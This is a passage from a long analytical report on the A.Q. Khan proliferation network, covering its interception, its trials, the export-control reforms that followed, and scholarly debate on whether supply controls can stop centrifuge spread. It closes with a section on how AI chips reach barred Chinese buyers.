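The best argument for patience is that American complaints failed when they came without much evidence. In January 1999 Strobe Talbott, the deputy secretary of state, asked Pakistan's prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, to end the nuclear trade with North Korea. Sharif replied that the two countries cooperated only on conventional military equipment. Feroz Khan, a retired Pakistani brigadier unrelated to A.Q. Khan, said that such warnings were too vague to act on. In late 2003 the Americans returned with evidence from Libya, and Pakistan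 put A.Q. Khan under house arrest.

George Perkovich of the Carnegie Endowment saw no benefit in waiting, given what Iran and North Korea had received. His criticism fits the 1990s better than the last three years of the operation, because Iran's last known parts from the network arrived in 1997. But Libya received its warhead documents in late 2001 or early 2002, at least 18 months after the agencies identified it as a suspected customer. John Wolf, a State Department official who called the operation "a textbook case of government doing things right", was not sure that either agency had known about the documents before Libya gave up its programme.

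The hardware that reached Libya in those years did little harm because the rotors never arrived and Libya surrendered the rest, but the agencies could not have counted on either outcome. The delay also gave the network time to destroy evidence. Its members realised someone was watching them and began shredding papers and deleting emails in the summer of 2002, more than a year before the agencies acted.

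### The BBC China

In August 2003 British intelligence received a tip about a shipment due to leave Malaysia for Libya. It was SCOPE's fourth shipment, according to RUSI's *AQ Khan Redux*. According to OODA Loop's *A Tale of Nuclear Proliferation*, American satellites followed it to Dubai, where the parts were relabelled "used machinery" and moved to a German-owned ship, the BBC China. Urs Tinner later said he had tipped off the Americans about a delivery, Swissinfo reported, but Swiss prosecutors could not establish whether this was true.

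American officials told the German authorities, who contacted the shipowner just after the BBC China had passed through the Suez Canal, according to Dawn. DW's *German Ship Seized with Uranium-Making Parts for Libya* reported that the company cooperated and that a US Navy ship escorted the freighter to port. On 4 October, the authorities unloaded five containers of SCOPE's parts in the southern Italian port of Taranto.

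Officials valued the cargo at tens of millions of dollars, according to HeraldNet's *Parts interception may have forced Libya's hand* (2003). But SCOPE's entire order, spread over four shipments, was worth about $3.4 million. The officials may have used the price Libya paid the network, or they may have exaggerated.

The searchers missed another container, which held L-2 components. It reached Libya in March 2004, according to an IAEA report quoted by the Mail & Guardian. It may have contained some of the Turkish parts that nobody intercepted. The date is odd because a ship needs only a few days to sail from Taranto to Libya, so someone may have unloaded the container elsewhere and sent it on later.

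By March Libya had renounced its weapons programme, and it handed the parts over to the IAEA and the United States. Libyan officials said some of the centrifuge components they had ordered had never arrived. An American official told the Arms Control Association that the suppliers might have cheated Libya, the goods might have gone back to the sender, or somebody else might have them (*IAEA: Questions Remain About Libya*).

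American officials disagreed about whether the seizure had persuaded Libya to give up. Saif al-Islam Qaddafi had approached a British agent in March 2003, nearly seven months before the seizure, and his father's government wanted economic sanctions lifted. One senior official told reporters that the seizure had sped up the talks, while another said it was hard to reach a definite conclusion. It is plausible that the seizure sped up the talks, because the parts proved that Libya was still buying centrifuges while it negotiated. Libya announced its decision on 19 December.

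The following month, American, British and IAEA teams arrived to dismantle about 500 tons of equipment. The Libyans handed over the warhead documents in two plastic shopping bags. One held about 100 production drawings, and the other held hundreds of pages of handwritten notes and unclassified papers.

Meanwhile, other members of the network were hearing about the seizure. The Mail & Guardian reported that someone in South Africa, where the plant's pipework was waiting in containers, allegedly received a text message that said "The bird must be destroyed, feathers and all", but the pipework survived. Albright and Hinderstein suspect that governments announced the seizure too soon, prompting other members to destroy evidence, though the shredding had started long before.

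### Khan's confession and the question of state approval

The United States confronted Musharraf with evidence against Khan before Libya's announcement. Colin Powell, the secretary of state, recalled telling Musharraf in early 2004 that Washington would go public within a few weeks and that he needed to deal with the matter first. On 4 February Khan confessed on television and said he alone was responsible. Pakistan's government immediately gave him a conditional pardon and kept him under house arrest. It refused to let foreign investigators question him, although the IAEA could send written questions. It detained many other Pakistanis but had not prosecuted any of them by 2005.

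Khan later said that he had only followed government orders. Albright and Rietz largely doubt this and link it to his efforts to restore his reputation. His confession deserves similar suspicion, because he made it in custody, received a pardon for it, and cleared everyone who could have punished him. What each sale required is better evidence of whether he acted on orders, and that evidence differs from customer to customer.

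The case that Pakistan's government approved Khan's dealings is strongest for North Korea. Pakistan was buying missiles from North Korea, so its government had a reason to want good relations. Talbott's complaint had also alerted the prime minister at least a year before the shipment that Khan later described. Albright and Rietz conclude that Khan went beyond what the government had approved for North Korea, which implies that it had approved something.

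The Libyan sale looks more like private business. Musharraf's aides said he had imposed the first audit requirements on Khan's laboratory soon after taking power in 1999, and he eventually removed Khan as its head. In the same period, Khan found new suppliers in Malaysia and South Africa. He would have had less reason to do so if he had been acting for the state, although Pakistan may not have had enough P-2 centrifuges to sell. Some goods apparently still came from Pakistan. Tahir told the Malaysian police that Khan had said uranium gas and centrifuges were flown to Libya. If this second-hand account is true, someone at a Pakistani airport either helped or failed to check the cargo.

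The sales to Iran are harder to classify. They began when relations between Iran and Pakistan were briefly improving, and Khan blamed General Beg and Benazir Bhutto's office for at least one delivery. Beg denied it. Albright and Rietz believe Khan acted outside government authority.

Feroz Khan recalled that A.Q. Khan had asked for, and received, "autonomy and an unlimited budget". This meant A.Q. Khan could have sold a great deal without asking anyone. But Pakistani governments chose to leave him unsupervised and, according to Albright and Hinderstein, blocked investigations of his trade for almost two decades. It therefore seems unlikely that he acted entirely alone, though nobody has shown that the sales to Iran and Libya were state policy.

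### The trials

Albright and Rietz estimate that the network had upwards of 50 key people. Few of them ever faced a judge. These are the best-known cases:

| Country | Person | Charge | Outcome | Sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | Gotthard Lerch | Helping to supply Libya's centrifuge plant | Conviction, 2008 | Five and a half years, of which he served two |
| South Africa | Gerhard Wisser and Daniel Geiges | Making equipment for a centrifuge plant | Guilty plea by Wisser, 2007; conviction of both | Up to 18 years on paper; in practice five years' conditional imprisonment, mostly house arrest |
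| Switzerland | Urs and Marco Tinner | Aiding a nuclear weapons programme | Guilty pleas, 2012 | 50 and 41 months, already served |
| Switzerland | Friedrich Tinner | Aiding a nuclear weapons programme | Guilty plea, 2012 | Two years, suspended |
| Malaysia | B.S.A. Tahir | None | Four years' detention without charge | None |
| Pakistan | A.Q. Khan | None | Pardon, 2004 | None; several years' house arrest |

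The Tinners' prison terms come from DW (2012). Albright and Rietz report 2.4 years for Marco, but DW's figure of 41 months fits his detention from September 2005 to January 2009.

The Swiss case nearly collapsed because the government destroyed the evidence. *Charges filed in the Tinner case* (Office of the Attorney General of Switzerland, 2011) states that prosecutors opened proceedings against the two brothers in October 2004 and added their father in August 2005. The material prosecutors seized included plans for nuclear weapons. In July 2006 the American attorney general told the Swiss justice minister about them.

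Senior American officials were already pressing Switzerland to treat the Tinners leniently and leave the CIA's agents alone. In the summer of 2007 the Swiss government refused to let prosecutors pursue the family's work for foreign intelligence services. That November it ordered the destruction of everything investigators had seized from the Tinners, about 900,000 files on more than 80 computer drives.

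The Swiss government said it wanted to keep the weapon plans out of the wrong hands. GPDel's *Fall Tinner* (2009), a report by the parliamentary delegation that oversees the Swiss intelligence services, judged the destruction order disproportionate. Ministers had waited 16 months before considering the risk, there was no specific threat, and they could have improved the plans' security. They destroyed the other evidence too because nobody had separated it from the plans in time.

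The United States had suggested handing the plans to a nuclear-armed state that could lawfully keep them, with continued access for Swiss prosecutors. The Swiss government never considered this and expected the destruction of the files to end the case. It maintained that it had acted within the law, according to the EJPD's *Fall Tinner*, a justice ministry statement from June 2009.

In December 2008 a prosecutor found 39 binders of copies in his own office's archive. The police had made the copies in 2006 to save the prosecutors the photocopying, and everyone had forgotten them, according to the parliamentary oversight committees' annual report, GPK and GPDel's *Jahresbericht 2009* (2010). An IAEA expert sorted the papers. This time the government decided to destroy only the weapon plans and keep the enrichment papers available to prosecutors, according to EJPD's *Fall Tinner* (July 2009).

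The recovered papers and evidence still held by other governments were enough to rebuild the case. The Tinners admitted that they had knowingly helped Libya's weapons programme from the late 1990s until June 2003, the month of their contract with the CIA. Prosecutors dropped several other offences because the time limit for prosecuting them had passed.

On 25 September 2012 the court reluctantly accepted the plea deal. Jordans and Keaten reported in *Court finds 3 Swiss guilty of aiding nuclear ring* that the deal cited the family's work for the CIA as a mitigating circumstance. The judges thought the Tinners had cooperated mainly for money and for fear of the consequences of refusing, and they said the sentences were only a fifth of the maximum. But they accepted the deal because they feared that a full trial would collapse and the family would go free.

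Other cases failed for different reasons. In February 2004, the Malaysian police chief said that Tahir had committed no crime in Malaysia and was free to leave (Fox News, *Confessed nuclear black marketeer freed*). The authorities later detained him under an internal security law that did not require a trial. They also cleared SCOPE, which later closed. The prime minister's son had a stake in SCOPE's parent company (Taipei Times, 2008). There is no evidence that he influenced the inquiry, but his stake is another reason not to rely on the police's account alone.

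Pakistan did not put Khan on trial because he was too popular there and Musharraf's hold on power was too weak. In several countries, prosecutors had to prove that a supplier knew what his goods were for, sometimes without knowing what investigators elsewhere had learned about him. The Swiss asked 18 states for legal help, but the United States, which probably knew the most about the Tinners, gave them none.

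Albright and Rietz's own figures cast doubt on their view that the Swiss verdict is a strong deterrent. The judges heard that the Tinners had received 22.5 million Swiss francs from Tahir, and neither Urs nor Marco Tinner had to return to prison. Apart from Tahir, few members of the network spent longer in custody than the two brothers, who had helped to expose it.

### Why arrests could not recover the designs

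Much of the network's design information was electronic, as the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2008) noted, and it covered both centrifuges and weapons. Investigators could seize centrifuges and arrest dealers, but they could not be sure of finding every copy of a design file, because files could be emailed or copied to disks.

The Swiss government could not find all the paper copies in its own offices. It overlooked the 39 binders and the copies sent to two courts during appeals, and it had no power over copies held by foreign governments and the IAEA. A memory stick that a smuggler wanted to hide would have been much harder to find. Albright and Rietz wrote in 2012 that the Tinners might still have centrifuge and weapon designs.

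Albright and Hinderstein considered the network's library of designs and manufacturing manuals the key to its success, and warned that it could form the core of a new network. With these files, a new group would not have to steal designs or go through a long search for one that worked, but its engineers would still need practice, as Libya had found. Manuals that explain how to make each part convey more of a maker's skill than drawings do, so electronic copies of them may have made the need for practice somewhat less of a barrier.

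Arrests did not remove all of the network's contacts. In 2005 investigators told the Los Angeles Times that parts of the network seemed to be buying for Pakistan again. The investigators had recently stopped a shipment of high-strength aluminium for centrifuges.

### Four reforms

In April 2004 the UN Security Council passed Resolution 1540, which requires every state to control sensitive exports and to make it a crime to help non-state groups obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Before then, many countries had no such obligation. The Nuclear Suppliers Group was voluntary, and Malaysia was not a member. The export control requirement was more relevant to Khan than the criminal one, because his known customers were governments.

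Albright and Hinderstein expected uneven results. Some developing countries resented an obligation they had not negotiated, and others lacked the staff to enforce it. Nearly every UN member has since reported on its laws at least once, and the Council has extended the monitoring committee's mandate to 2032. The United Arab Emirates passed an export control law in 2007, and Malaysia did so in 2010. These laws closed gaps that the network had used, but they do not guarantee that customs officers will inspect the right shipments.

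The United States launched the Proliferation Security Initiative in May 2003 to coordinate the interception of weapons-related cargo in transit. A State Department spokesman cited the BBC China as proof of its value, but that ship's interception depended on good intelligence and a cooperative shipowner, and governments could have had both without the initiative. The initiative is a set of joint activities with no organisation or dedicated budget, and it gives states no new right to board ships. More than 100 states have endorsed it, including Malaysia and the UAE, but China and India have not.

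The third reform targeted goods just outside the control lists, such as some of the machine tools for Libya's workshop. In May 2004 the members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group agreed that all of them should adopt a catch-all control. Many already had one, including the United States. The EU's had been in force since 1995, yet the network obtained tools from Spain and Italy several years later. Catch-all controls depended on someone becoming suspicious, a problem that governments now face with AI chips.

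The members also told one another which exports they had refused but not which they had approved, so a buyer could collect parts from several countries without anyone seeing the pattern. Albright and Hinderstein wanted the group to share approvals of key items too, and to notify the IAEA of both approvals and refusals. They also wanted members to improve their enforcement before the group expanded, since South Africa and Turkey had failed to stop their own firms. The group has since grown to 48 members, but Malaysia and the UAE have not joined.

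Transshipment through hubs such as the UAE was a related gap. The UK Parliament's *Quadripartite Select Committee Written Evidence* described Britain's new controls as fairly adequate against the loopholes Khan had used, but said there was considerable room for improvement in the UAE. It recommended warning British exporters about orders from such hubs.

The fourth reform was wider use of the Additional Protocol, because ordinary inspections had failed to find the secret work in Iran and Libya. States that accept it must report exports of specifically nuclear equipment, but these reports are unlikely to reveal smuggled goods because smugglers do not describe them as nuclear. Albright and Hinderstein argued that reports on dual-use goods, which have both civilian and nuclear uses, would help more. Smugglers often export these goods under a licence that states a false end use, so inspectors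 could compare the licence with what they found in the buyer's country.

The protocol is also voluntary. Albright and Hinderstein expected the Nuclear Suppliers Group to make it a condition of nuclear supply in 2005, but the group did not agree on a general rule. In 2011 the group made the protocol a condition only for exports of enrichment and reprocessing technology, with an exception for states in certain regional inspection arrangements. About 140 states now have a protocol in force. Libya's took effect in August 2006. Iran signed one in December 2003, never ratified it, and stopped applying it in February 2021.

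## Whether supply controls could have stopped centrifuges spreading, 2004 to 2026

Libya surrendered its centrifuges, but Iran and North Korea continued without the network, and each built far more machines than it had bought. Specialists disagree about whether tighter export controls could have prevented this. Some think these countries could not have built centrifuges without foreign designs and goods. Others think almost any state could, or that the main difficulty is training and managing engineers.

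### Iran's own centrifuges

Iran started with the IR-1, its version of the P-1, and had about 3,000 of them by late 2007. By 2014 the total was 19,000, according to *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation* by Peter Jenkins, who was Britain's ambassador to the IAEA when the Khan network collapsed.

Nearly all of these were still IR-1s. Iranian engineers had worked on better machines since the private contractor's tests in 2002 and 2003, and developed several types of their own, including the IR-2m, the IR-4 and the IR-6. The new rotors were made mainly of carbon fibre, so Iran no longer needed the maraging steel tubes of the P-2 design. But by 2014, 18 years after the network handed over the P-2 drawings, Iran had installed only about 1,000 IR-2m centrifuges.

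A 2015 agreement with six world powers allowed Iran to enrich uranium with only 5,060 IR-1 centrifuges. Iran could keep about 1,000 others installed but not enrich uranium with them, and it had to put most of the rest in storage. The United States withdrew from the agreement in 2018. Iran began to breach the limits a year later and then installed newer models in large numbers. In November 2021 Radio Farda, an American-funded Persian-language broadcaster, cited a Wall Street Journal report that a workshop at Karaj, near Tehran, had resumed producing advanced centrifuges. A senior diplomat said the IAEA could not tell whether the workshop was operating, because Iran would not let inspectors in.

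By June 2025 Iran had almost 22,000 centrifuges at three plants. Israel attacked its nuclear sites that month, and the United States joined in. The attacks destroyed or disabled every installed centrifuge and Iran's ability to make more, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring and NPT Safeguards Reports* (2025). For 15 years the institute had estimated how quickly Iran could produce weapons-grade uranium. It stopped after the attacks, partly because it could not tell whether Iran had built other centrifuges but not yet installed them.

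The IAEA could not tell either, reporting in June 2026 that it had no figure for the number of centrifuges because Iran had kept inspectors out of its centrifuge workshops since February 2021. It estimated that Iran held 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60 percent on the day the attacks began. That would be enough for 11 bombs, by the institute's estimate of what one requires. Iranian officials say the damage has stopped enrichment, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*, but inspectors have not been able to check.

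Iran declared a fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan, to the IAEA on 12 June 2025. Inspectors planned to visit the next day, but the bombing started first. A second war began in February 2026. In a confidential report of 13 November 2026, the agency said it still did not know the plant's exact location or whether it contained nuclear material, according to CNA's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* adds that inspectors visited the Bushehr power reactor in September, the same month the agency's board referred Iran to the UN Security Council.

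Iraq offers a partial precedent for what may remain in Iran after the bombing. UN inspectors systematically destroyed Iraq's nuclear equipment after the 1991 Gulf War, but its scientists and technicians still had "a formidable amount of 'know-how'" (Albright, 1997, *Iraq's Programs to Make Highly Enriched Uranium and Plutonium for Nuclear Weapons*). Iraq never rebuilt its programme, but it was under a severe embargo and had inspectors in the country for most of the 1990s. Iran's engineers have built many more centrifuges than Iraq's did, and no inspectors are watching them.

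### North Korea's enrichment halls

In 2010, North Korea showed American visitors its enrichment plant at Yongbyon and told them it held 2,000 centrifuges. North Korea later built another plant at Kangson, near Pyongyang, and probably has a third site at Kusong, according to The Korea Times' *N. Korea external works on enrichment facility extension complete* (2026). South Korea's unification minister said in 2025 that the North was running four enrichment facilities.

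North Korea built its newest enrichment plant, at Yongbyon, quickly. Satellite images date the start of construction to mid-December 2024, and CSIS, a Washington research institute, judged the outside of the building largely complete by early June 2025. A year later Kim Jong Un walked between rows of centrifuges there. *North Korea Unveils New Enrichment Facility* (Davenport, 2026) reports that state media quoted him as saying the country's capacity to make weapons-grade material had more than doubled in five years. Kim had reason to exaggerate, but the new buildings make it hard to doubt that capacity has grown.

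The IAEA identified the building by comparing photographs from Kim's visit with satellite images taken during its construction. The agency thinks the plant has room for up to 28 cascades on two floors (The Straits Times, *North Korea builds new Yongbyon uranium enrichment facility, IAEA says*). An annex at Kangson seems to have started operating in January 2026. On 18 November, the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, told its board that builders had extended the original Yongbyon plant between mid-September and late October.

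VERTIC, a British research group on arms control verification, estimates that North Korea's known enrichment plants can perform about 90,900 separative work units (SWU) a year, enough to make 375 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium (cited in International Panel on Fissile Materials, *New enrichment facility in North Korea*, 2026). This is nearly twice the capacity that Libya ordered from Khan. North Korea would need about 18,000 centrifuges to reach it if they perform like the P-2, but no inspector has been in the country since 2009 to count them or see how well they run.

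It is also unclear how much foreign help North Korea still gets. Grossi said in April 2026 the agency had seen no evidence of Russian technology in the weapons programme, according to Newsmax's *UN Watchdog* (2026). North Korea may still import metals, electronics or machine tools, which satellite pictures of roofs would not show.

### The case that nearly any state can build one

R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at MIT who once advised the State Department, thinks export controls were never going to stop centrifuges from spreading. In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014), he argues that nearly every state can now build the basic centrifuge of the 1960s without foreign help or goods that export controls can restrict. The technology has stayed the same for half a century, while ordinary workshops and engineering schools in developing countries have improved.

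His main evidence is the history of centrifuge development in twenty countries. He also drew on secret American and British studies since made public, examined what a centrifuge requires, and interviewed the technical directors of programmes in nearly a dozen countries, including Pakistan and Iran. An MIT News *3 Questions* interview with him gives the number of programmes as 21, perhaps because one country had two.

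Kemp examined whether each country had outside help and how much skill and equipment it needed. According to Jenkins, he found that 13 of 20 countries built enrichment facilities without outside help. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reports that 14 acquired centrifuges "using only a minimum of technical and human resources". The two counts may measure slightly different things, since a country can receive a little help and still run a small programme.

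Some of the teams were small. Australia had between three and six researchers on its centrifuge for the first three years, and Brazil began with between ten and twenty people. Information was not hard to get either. In 1960 Zippe wrote a report on his centrifuge work at the University of Virginia, and the head of Iraq's programme later said he had obtained a copy from an Italian on the original distribution list. When a Swedish technical university asked for a copy in 1965, Virginia replied that it had run out of spares.

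Kemp estimates that a handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians could build a plant able to enrich enough uranium for one bomb a year. The plant would fit in a school cafeteria and run on a single diesel generator, and might have cost as little as $20 million in 2014 (quoted in Milan 2025, *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons*). Libya paid between $40 million and $100 million for a plant that never worked. On these figures, it might have done better to hire its own engineers, though it may not have been able to find any.

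### What the twenty histories leave open

Building a centrifuge is much easier than building an enrichment plant. Zippe's machine in Virginia performed less than half a SWU a year, and a German improvement on it about one. By Albright and Hinderstein's figures for Iran, a bomb takes roughly 4,000 SWU, so one bomb a year would require about 4,000 of the improved machines or more than 9,000 of the original. A few dozen technicians would have to make, balance and maintain all of them. Brazil's programme eventually employed between 100 and 150 people, and José Goldemberg, a former Brazilian science secretary, put its total development cost at about $250 million by 2005. That is over twelve times Kemp's lowest figure, though Brazil may well have spent more than a country that only wanted a bomb, because it was developing better centrifuges for an openly declared industry.

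The twenty countries are also an unrepresentative sample for conclusions about nearly all states. They all tried to develop centrifuges, and several, such as Italy and Sweden, had advanced industries. The sample leaves out governments that looked into centrifuges and decided they could not manage it. Kemp's broader claim therefore depends mostly on his analysis of the centrifuge itself, with the countries' histories as support.

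One of the old government studies, by Union Carbide, the company that ran American enrichment plants, only partly supports Kemp's conclusion. According to a summary by the National Security Archive, an American group that publishes declassified documents, the study estimated that an industrial country such as Sweden would take about five years to produce bomb material with centrifuges, and an intermediate one such as Brazil six and a half. A non-industrial country such as Egypt or Cuba would take about eight years, would need help from an industrial one, and would find it difficult to keep the plant completely secret. Kemp can answer that Egypt now has far more engineers and machine shops than it had during the Cold War.

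He concedes that export controls can still hold back better centrifuges and some other routes to a bomb. He also concedes that a state must know how to run a research programme, which he calls the remaining hard part. He thinks Libya, and possibly Iraq, failed mainly because of their own political and bureaucratic institutions.

### Whether Iran needed Khan

Albright and Hinderstein reach almost the opposite conclusion about Iran. They think Iran was unlikely to have succeeded without the network, which gave it a working design, sample parts, advice and a guide to what it needed to buy. If they are right, stopping the network in the 1980s could have prevented Iran's centrifuge programme, or at least set it back by many years.

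The IAEA's experts support them to some extent, since the experts did not believe Iran's early claim that it had built its centrifuges from published information and computer models. But the experts were looking at cascades of P-1s, a better machine than the one Kemp has in mind. Iran might have built cruder centrifuges on its own, though it would have needed more of them.

The two sides differ mainly in the question they ask. Albright and Hinderstein ask whether Iran could have built the centrifuges it did build without outside help, while Kemp asks whether a country like Iran could have built any centrifuge good enough for a bomb. Nobody can know which machine Iran would have chosen in the 1980s, but its early attempts to buy a complete nuclear industry from abroad suggest that its officials were then much more interested in buying technology than in developing it.

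There is better evidence that shortages of particular goods caused trouble. The South African firm that was to make rotors for Libya gave up because it could not obtain the right steel. Iran's contractor thought he could not make the P-2's steel rotor, and suppliers cancelled his large orders for magnets. Much earlier, in 1954, Washington prohibited a company in occupied Germany from selling centrifuges to Brazil, according to documents released by the National Security Archive (2015). German machines were running in Brazil by March 1959, so the ban delayed the sale by about five years. The delay made little practical difference, because the machines were so weak that they would have taken many years to produce enough material for a bomb.

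Iran's switch to carbon fibre shows how a determined buyer can respond to supply controls. Designing around the steel took time, and suitable carbon fibre was itself under export control, which may be one reason Iran had so few IR-2m machines in 2014. But its engineers understood the resulting centrifuges because they had designed much of them themselves, and by 2025 they had installed thousands.

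### Skill and management

A third group of scholars thinks that both sides pay too much attention to hardware. Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, two sociologists, interviewed American weapon designers for a 1995 article on tacit knowledge and nuclear weapons. They found that the designers relied heavily on judgement learned by working with experienced colleagues. The Soviet bomb project had detailed information about the American one from spies, and the British project had it from scientists who had worked on the American bomb, but both took longer than the American project. MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that if everyone stopped designing these weapons for long enough, the skill could be lost and later designers would have to reinvent much of it.

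Their subject was the bomb itself, which designers could test only rarely. A centrifuge engineer can test a rotor and try again the following week if it fails, so a beginner without a teacher can learn centrifuge work faster than bomb design. The team still needs working parts, patient managers and enough time, all of which Australia's handful of researchers had and Libya's team mostly lacked.

The political scientist Alexander Montgomery applied the argument to Khan's customers in 2005 and thought that other writers had exaggerated how much the network could do for them. In a 2013 essay, *Stop Helping Me*, he argued that foreign assistance can even impede a nuclear programme. This could happen if a government buys a design and commits its engineers to a machine that is too difficult for them, when they could have learned on a simpler one. The engineers may also spend years trying to repair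 someone else's bad parts, and their leaders may assume that enough money will solve the problem.

In *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* (2012), Jacques Hymans, another political scientist, compares bomb programmes since the Second World War. Successful programmes that began before 1970 took about seven years on average, and later ones took about 17, even though the necessary knowledge had spread. He blames the slowdown on the authoritarian rulers behind many of the later programmes, who interfered with their scientists, rewarded loyalty and demanded quick results. Scientists who fear their ruler are also less likely to report failures such as a broken rotor.

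The slowdown has other possible causes. Exporting states began to coordinate their controls in the mid-1970s, after India's nuclear test, so programmes after 1970 also had more trouble buying what they needed. By then, many of the most capable countries had promised not to build nuclear weapons. The governments that still tried were often poorer and less well organised, and would probably have been slow under any export controls. Hymans argues persuasively that bad management can ruin a programme, but the averages don't show how much of the ten-year difference it explains.

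### Pakistan, Iran and Libya compared

| Country | First designs from Urenco or the network | Main foreign goods | First uranium gas in a centrifuge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pakistan | 1974–75 | Metals, parts and machine tools from 1976 | By April 1978, according to Khan |
| Iran | 1987 | Parts of two P-1s in 1987; parts for 500 from 1994 | 1999 |
| Libya | 1991 | 20 complete L-1s and parts for 200 in 1997; L-2 parts mainly from 2002 | Never |

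Pakistan is a poor test of strict controls, because hardly anyone applied them while it was buying the most important goods. By the time the Dutch government largely blocked legal purchases in 1979, Pakistan had received most of its 6,200 steel tubes and, if Khan is right, had already enriched uranium. Pakistan took seven to ten years to get from the theft to weapons-grade material, close to the eight years that Union Carbide expected a non-industrial country to need with help. The stolen designs may therefore have made the programme possible without making it unusually fast.

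Kemp could point out that Pakistan's atomic energy commission had started work on centrifuges before Khan came home, and might eventually have succeeded with a simpler machine. Albright and Hinderstein could point to the long list of items Khan needed to buy. But the case fits Hymans's argument rather well, because Khan had an unlimited budget and very little interference. The same independence later allowed him to sell centrifuges to other countries.

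Iran had working designs and sample parts in 1987 but took another 12 years to test a centrifuge with uranium. This delay counts against the view that the drawings were the main obstacle. It also counts against Kemp's view, because a small team with a proven design should have done better if centrifuges are as easy to build as he says. One explanation is that the P-1 was a difficult first centrifuge to build. If so, Khan's design may have delayed a team that could have learned more from the simpler centrifuges of the 1960s.

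The second delivery supports Albright and Hinderstein's view, since Iran ran its first centrifuge on uranium about five years after the delivery began. But many of the parts were of poor quality, and Iran expanded its staff in the same period. Most plausibly, the parts helped once Iran had enough people to learn from them.

Libya had better hardware than Iran had in 1987 but achieved less. Its first centrifuge project failed even with a European expert's help, long before anyone was looking for P-2 rotors, and its engineers later took three years to run one of the complete machines they had bought. Export controls did little to cause these problems. They did contribute to the later failure to supply rotors, but even if thousands had arrived, the same engineers would have had to run them. Libya is therefore the strongest case for the view that skill and management matter more than goods, and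 Kemp accepts it as an exception to his argument.

### Preventing, delaying and revealing a programme

Much of the disagreement over whether supply controls "work" comes from not specifying what they are supposed to do. They could be meant to stop a state from ever enriching uranium, to delay it, or to alert other governments that it is trying.

Supply controls have a poor record of preventing the spread of centrifuges. Pakistan, Iran and North Korea all ended up with enrichment plants. Libya did not, and its lack of rotors made the programme easier to give up. But that was probably not the only reason, because Libya's leaders also wanted to escape economic sanctions, and American and British agents had been inside its supply network for years.

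Kemp concludes that governments should focus more on the reasons states want nuclear weapons, such as security threats and a desire for status. Jenkins largely agrees, and credits the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty with much of the restraint so far. He counts nine members known or suspected to have worked in secret after joining, and says that all but Iraq and Syria chose or were persuaded to stop well short of a weapon. His count is generous to the treaty, because North Korea was a member when it began its secret work, then left in 2003 and built the bomb.

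Iran's 2015 agreement is better evidence for the political approach. It put about two thirds of the country's centrifuges in storage, which decades of export controls had not come close to doing, and inspectors could monitor the result. But it worked only while both the United States and Iran were willing to keep to it. When it broke down, Iran still had the stored machines and the engineers.

Almost everyone accepts that controls can cause delay. Even Kemp grants that they force a state to develop more of the technology itself and spend time solving its own problems. The length of the delay is much harder to establish, because a slow programme may also be short of money, staff or political support. A refused licence for a lathe delayed Pakistan by only a few months. Controls may account for several of the roughly 17 years between Iran's receipt of the P-2 drawings and its first thousand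 IR-2m machines, but nobody has worked out how many.

A delay of a few years can be valuable if governments use the time. Libya's progress was slow, so it was still negotiating from weakness in 2003. North Korea's programme was probably delayed too, but the talks that might have made the delay useful failed, and it now has three or four enrichment sites.

Controls reveal programmes by forcing buyers to behave suspiciously. A buyer who cannot order a steel tube openly might use a Swiss postal address, a false end-user certificate or a detour through Dubai, each of which leaves papers or witnesses. This evidence has been useful even when the goods got through. In 2007, the IAEA relied partly on such records to check Iran's account of its first purchase.

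Kemp's basic centrifuge would largely defeat this kind of detection. If engineers can build it from ordinary metal in ordinary workshops, they may never place a suspicious order. The plant is also small and uses little power. Tighter controls could even make detection harder, because they encourage a state to make for itself what it would otherwise buy. A government that wants to monitor a rival may prefer the rival to keep buying from dealers it can watch, which is roughly what the CIA decided about Libya.

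Outsiders identified the new plant at Yongbyon because it looked like the one at Kangson and because Kim wanted people to see it. Iran's fourth plant, at Isfahan, has been harder to identify because Iran has not published photographs of it or said exactly where it is. Iran has also made most of its own centrifuge parts for years, so there are few foreign invoices from which to estimate how many centrifuges the plant might hold. Inspectors used to get that information by visiting the workshops that made the parts.

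## How AI chips reach barred buyers through intermediaries, 2022 to 2026

Iran eventually learned to make its own centrifuge parts, but a Chinese company that wants Nvidia's best chips cannot copy them, so it has to get finished ones from someone who has them. Some buyers have used the same methods as Khan's suppliers, including front companies, false papers and shipments through third countries. Others have rented chips abroad, which was often legal.

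### Which chips China could buy

In October 2022 BIS began to require a licence to export the most powerful AI chips to China. Its limits covered a chip's computing speed and how fast it exchanges data with other chips. Nvidia then made versions with slower data exchange that it could still sell in China, and in October 2023 BIS rewrote the limits to cover those too. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, needed no export licence until April 2025.

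The US then began to loosen its export controls. In August 2025 the White House announced that Nvidia and its rival AMD could sell some chips in China if they gave the US government 15 percent of the revenue, according to The Japan News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Visits Republicans as Debate over Intensifying AI Race* (2025). In December President Trump said that Nvidia could also ship the H200, an improved version of its H100, to vetted Chinese customers. This time the government planned to take 25 percent, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Trump's China-Nvidia Dealing Threatens DOJ Chip Smuggling Trial* (2026).

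Under a January 2026 rule, licensing officers were to consider H200 applications case by case instead of presuming they would refuse them. According to *САЩ са разрешили износа на близо 900 000 модерни чипа*, the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa's version of a Reuters report, the Commerce Department approved the sale of 879,000 advanced chips to Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026. These included 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, which are both on a Pentagon list of firms that allegedly support China's military. The House committee that released the figures did not know how many of the chips were delivered, and Nvidia says it has since stopped shipping H200s to China.

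Because of the permission, an H200 that reached Shanghai in early 2026 might have had a licence, whereas one that arrived a year earlier was almost certainly smuggled. Exporting one without a licence was illegal in both years.

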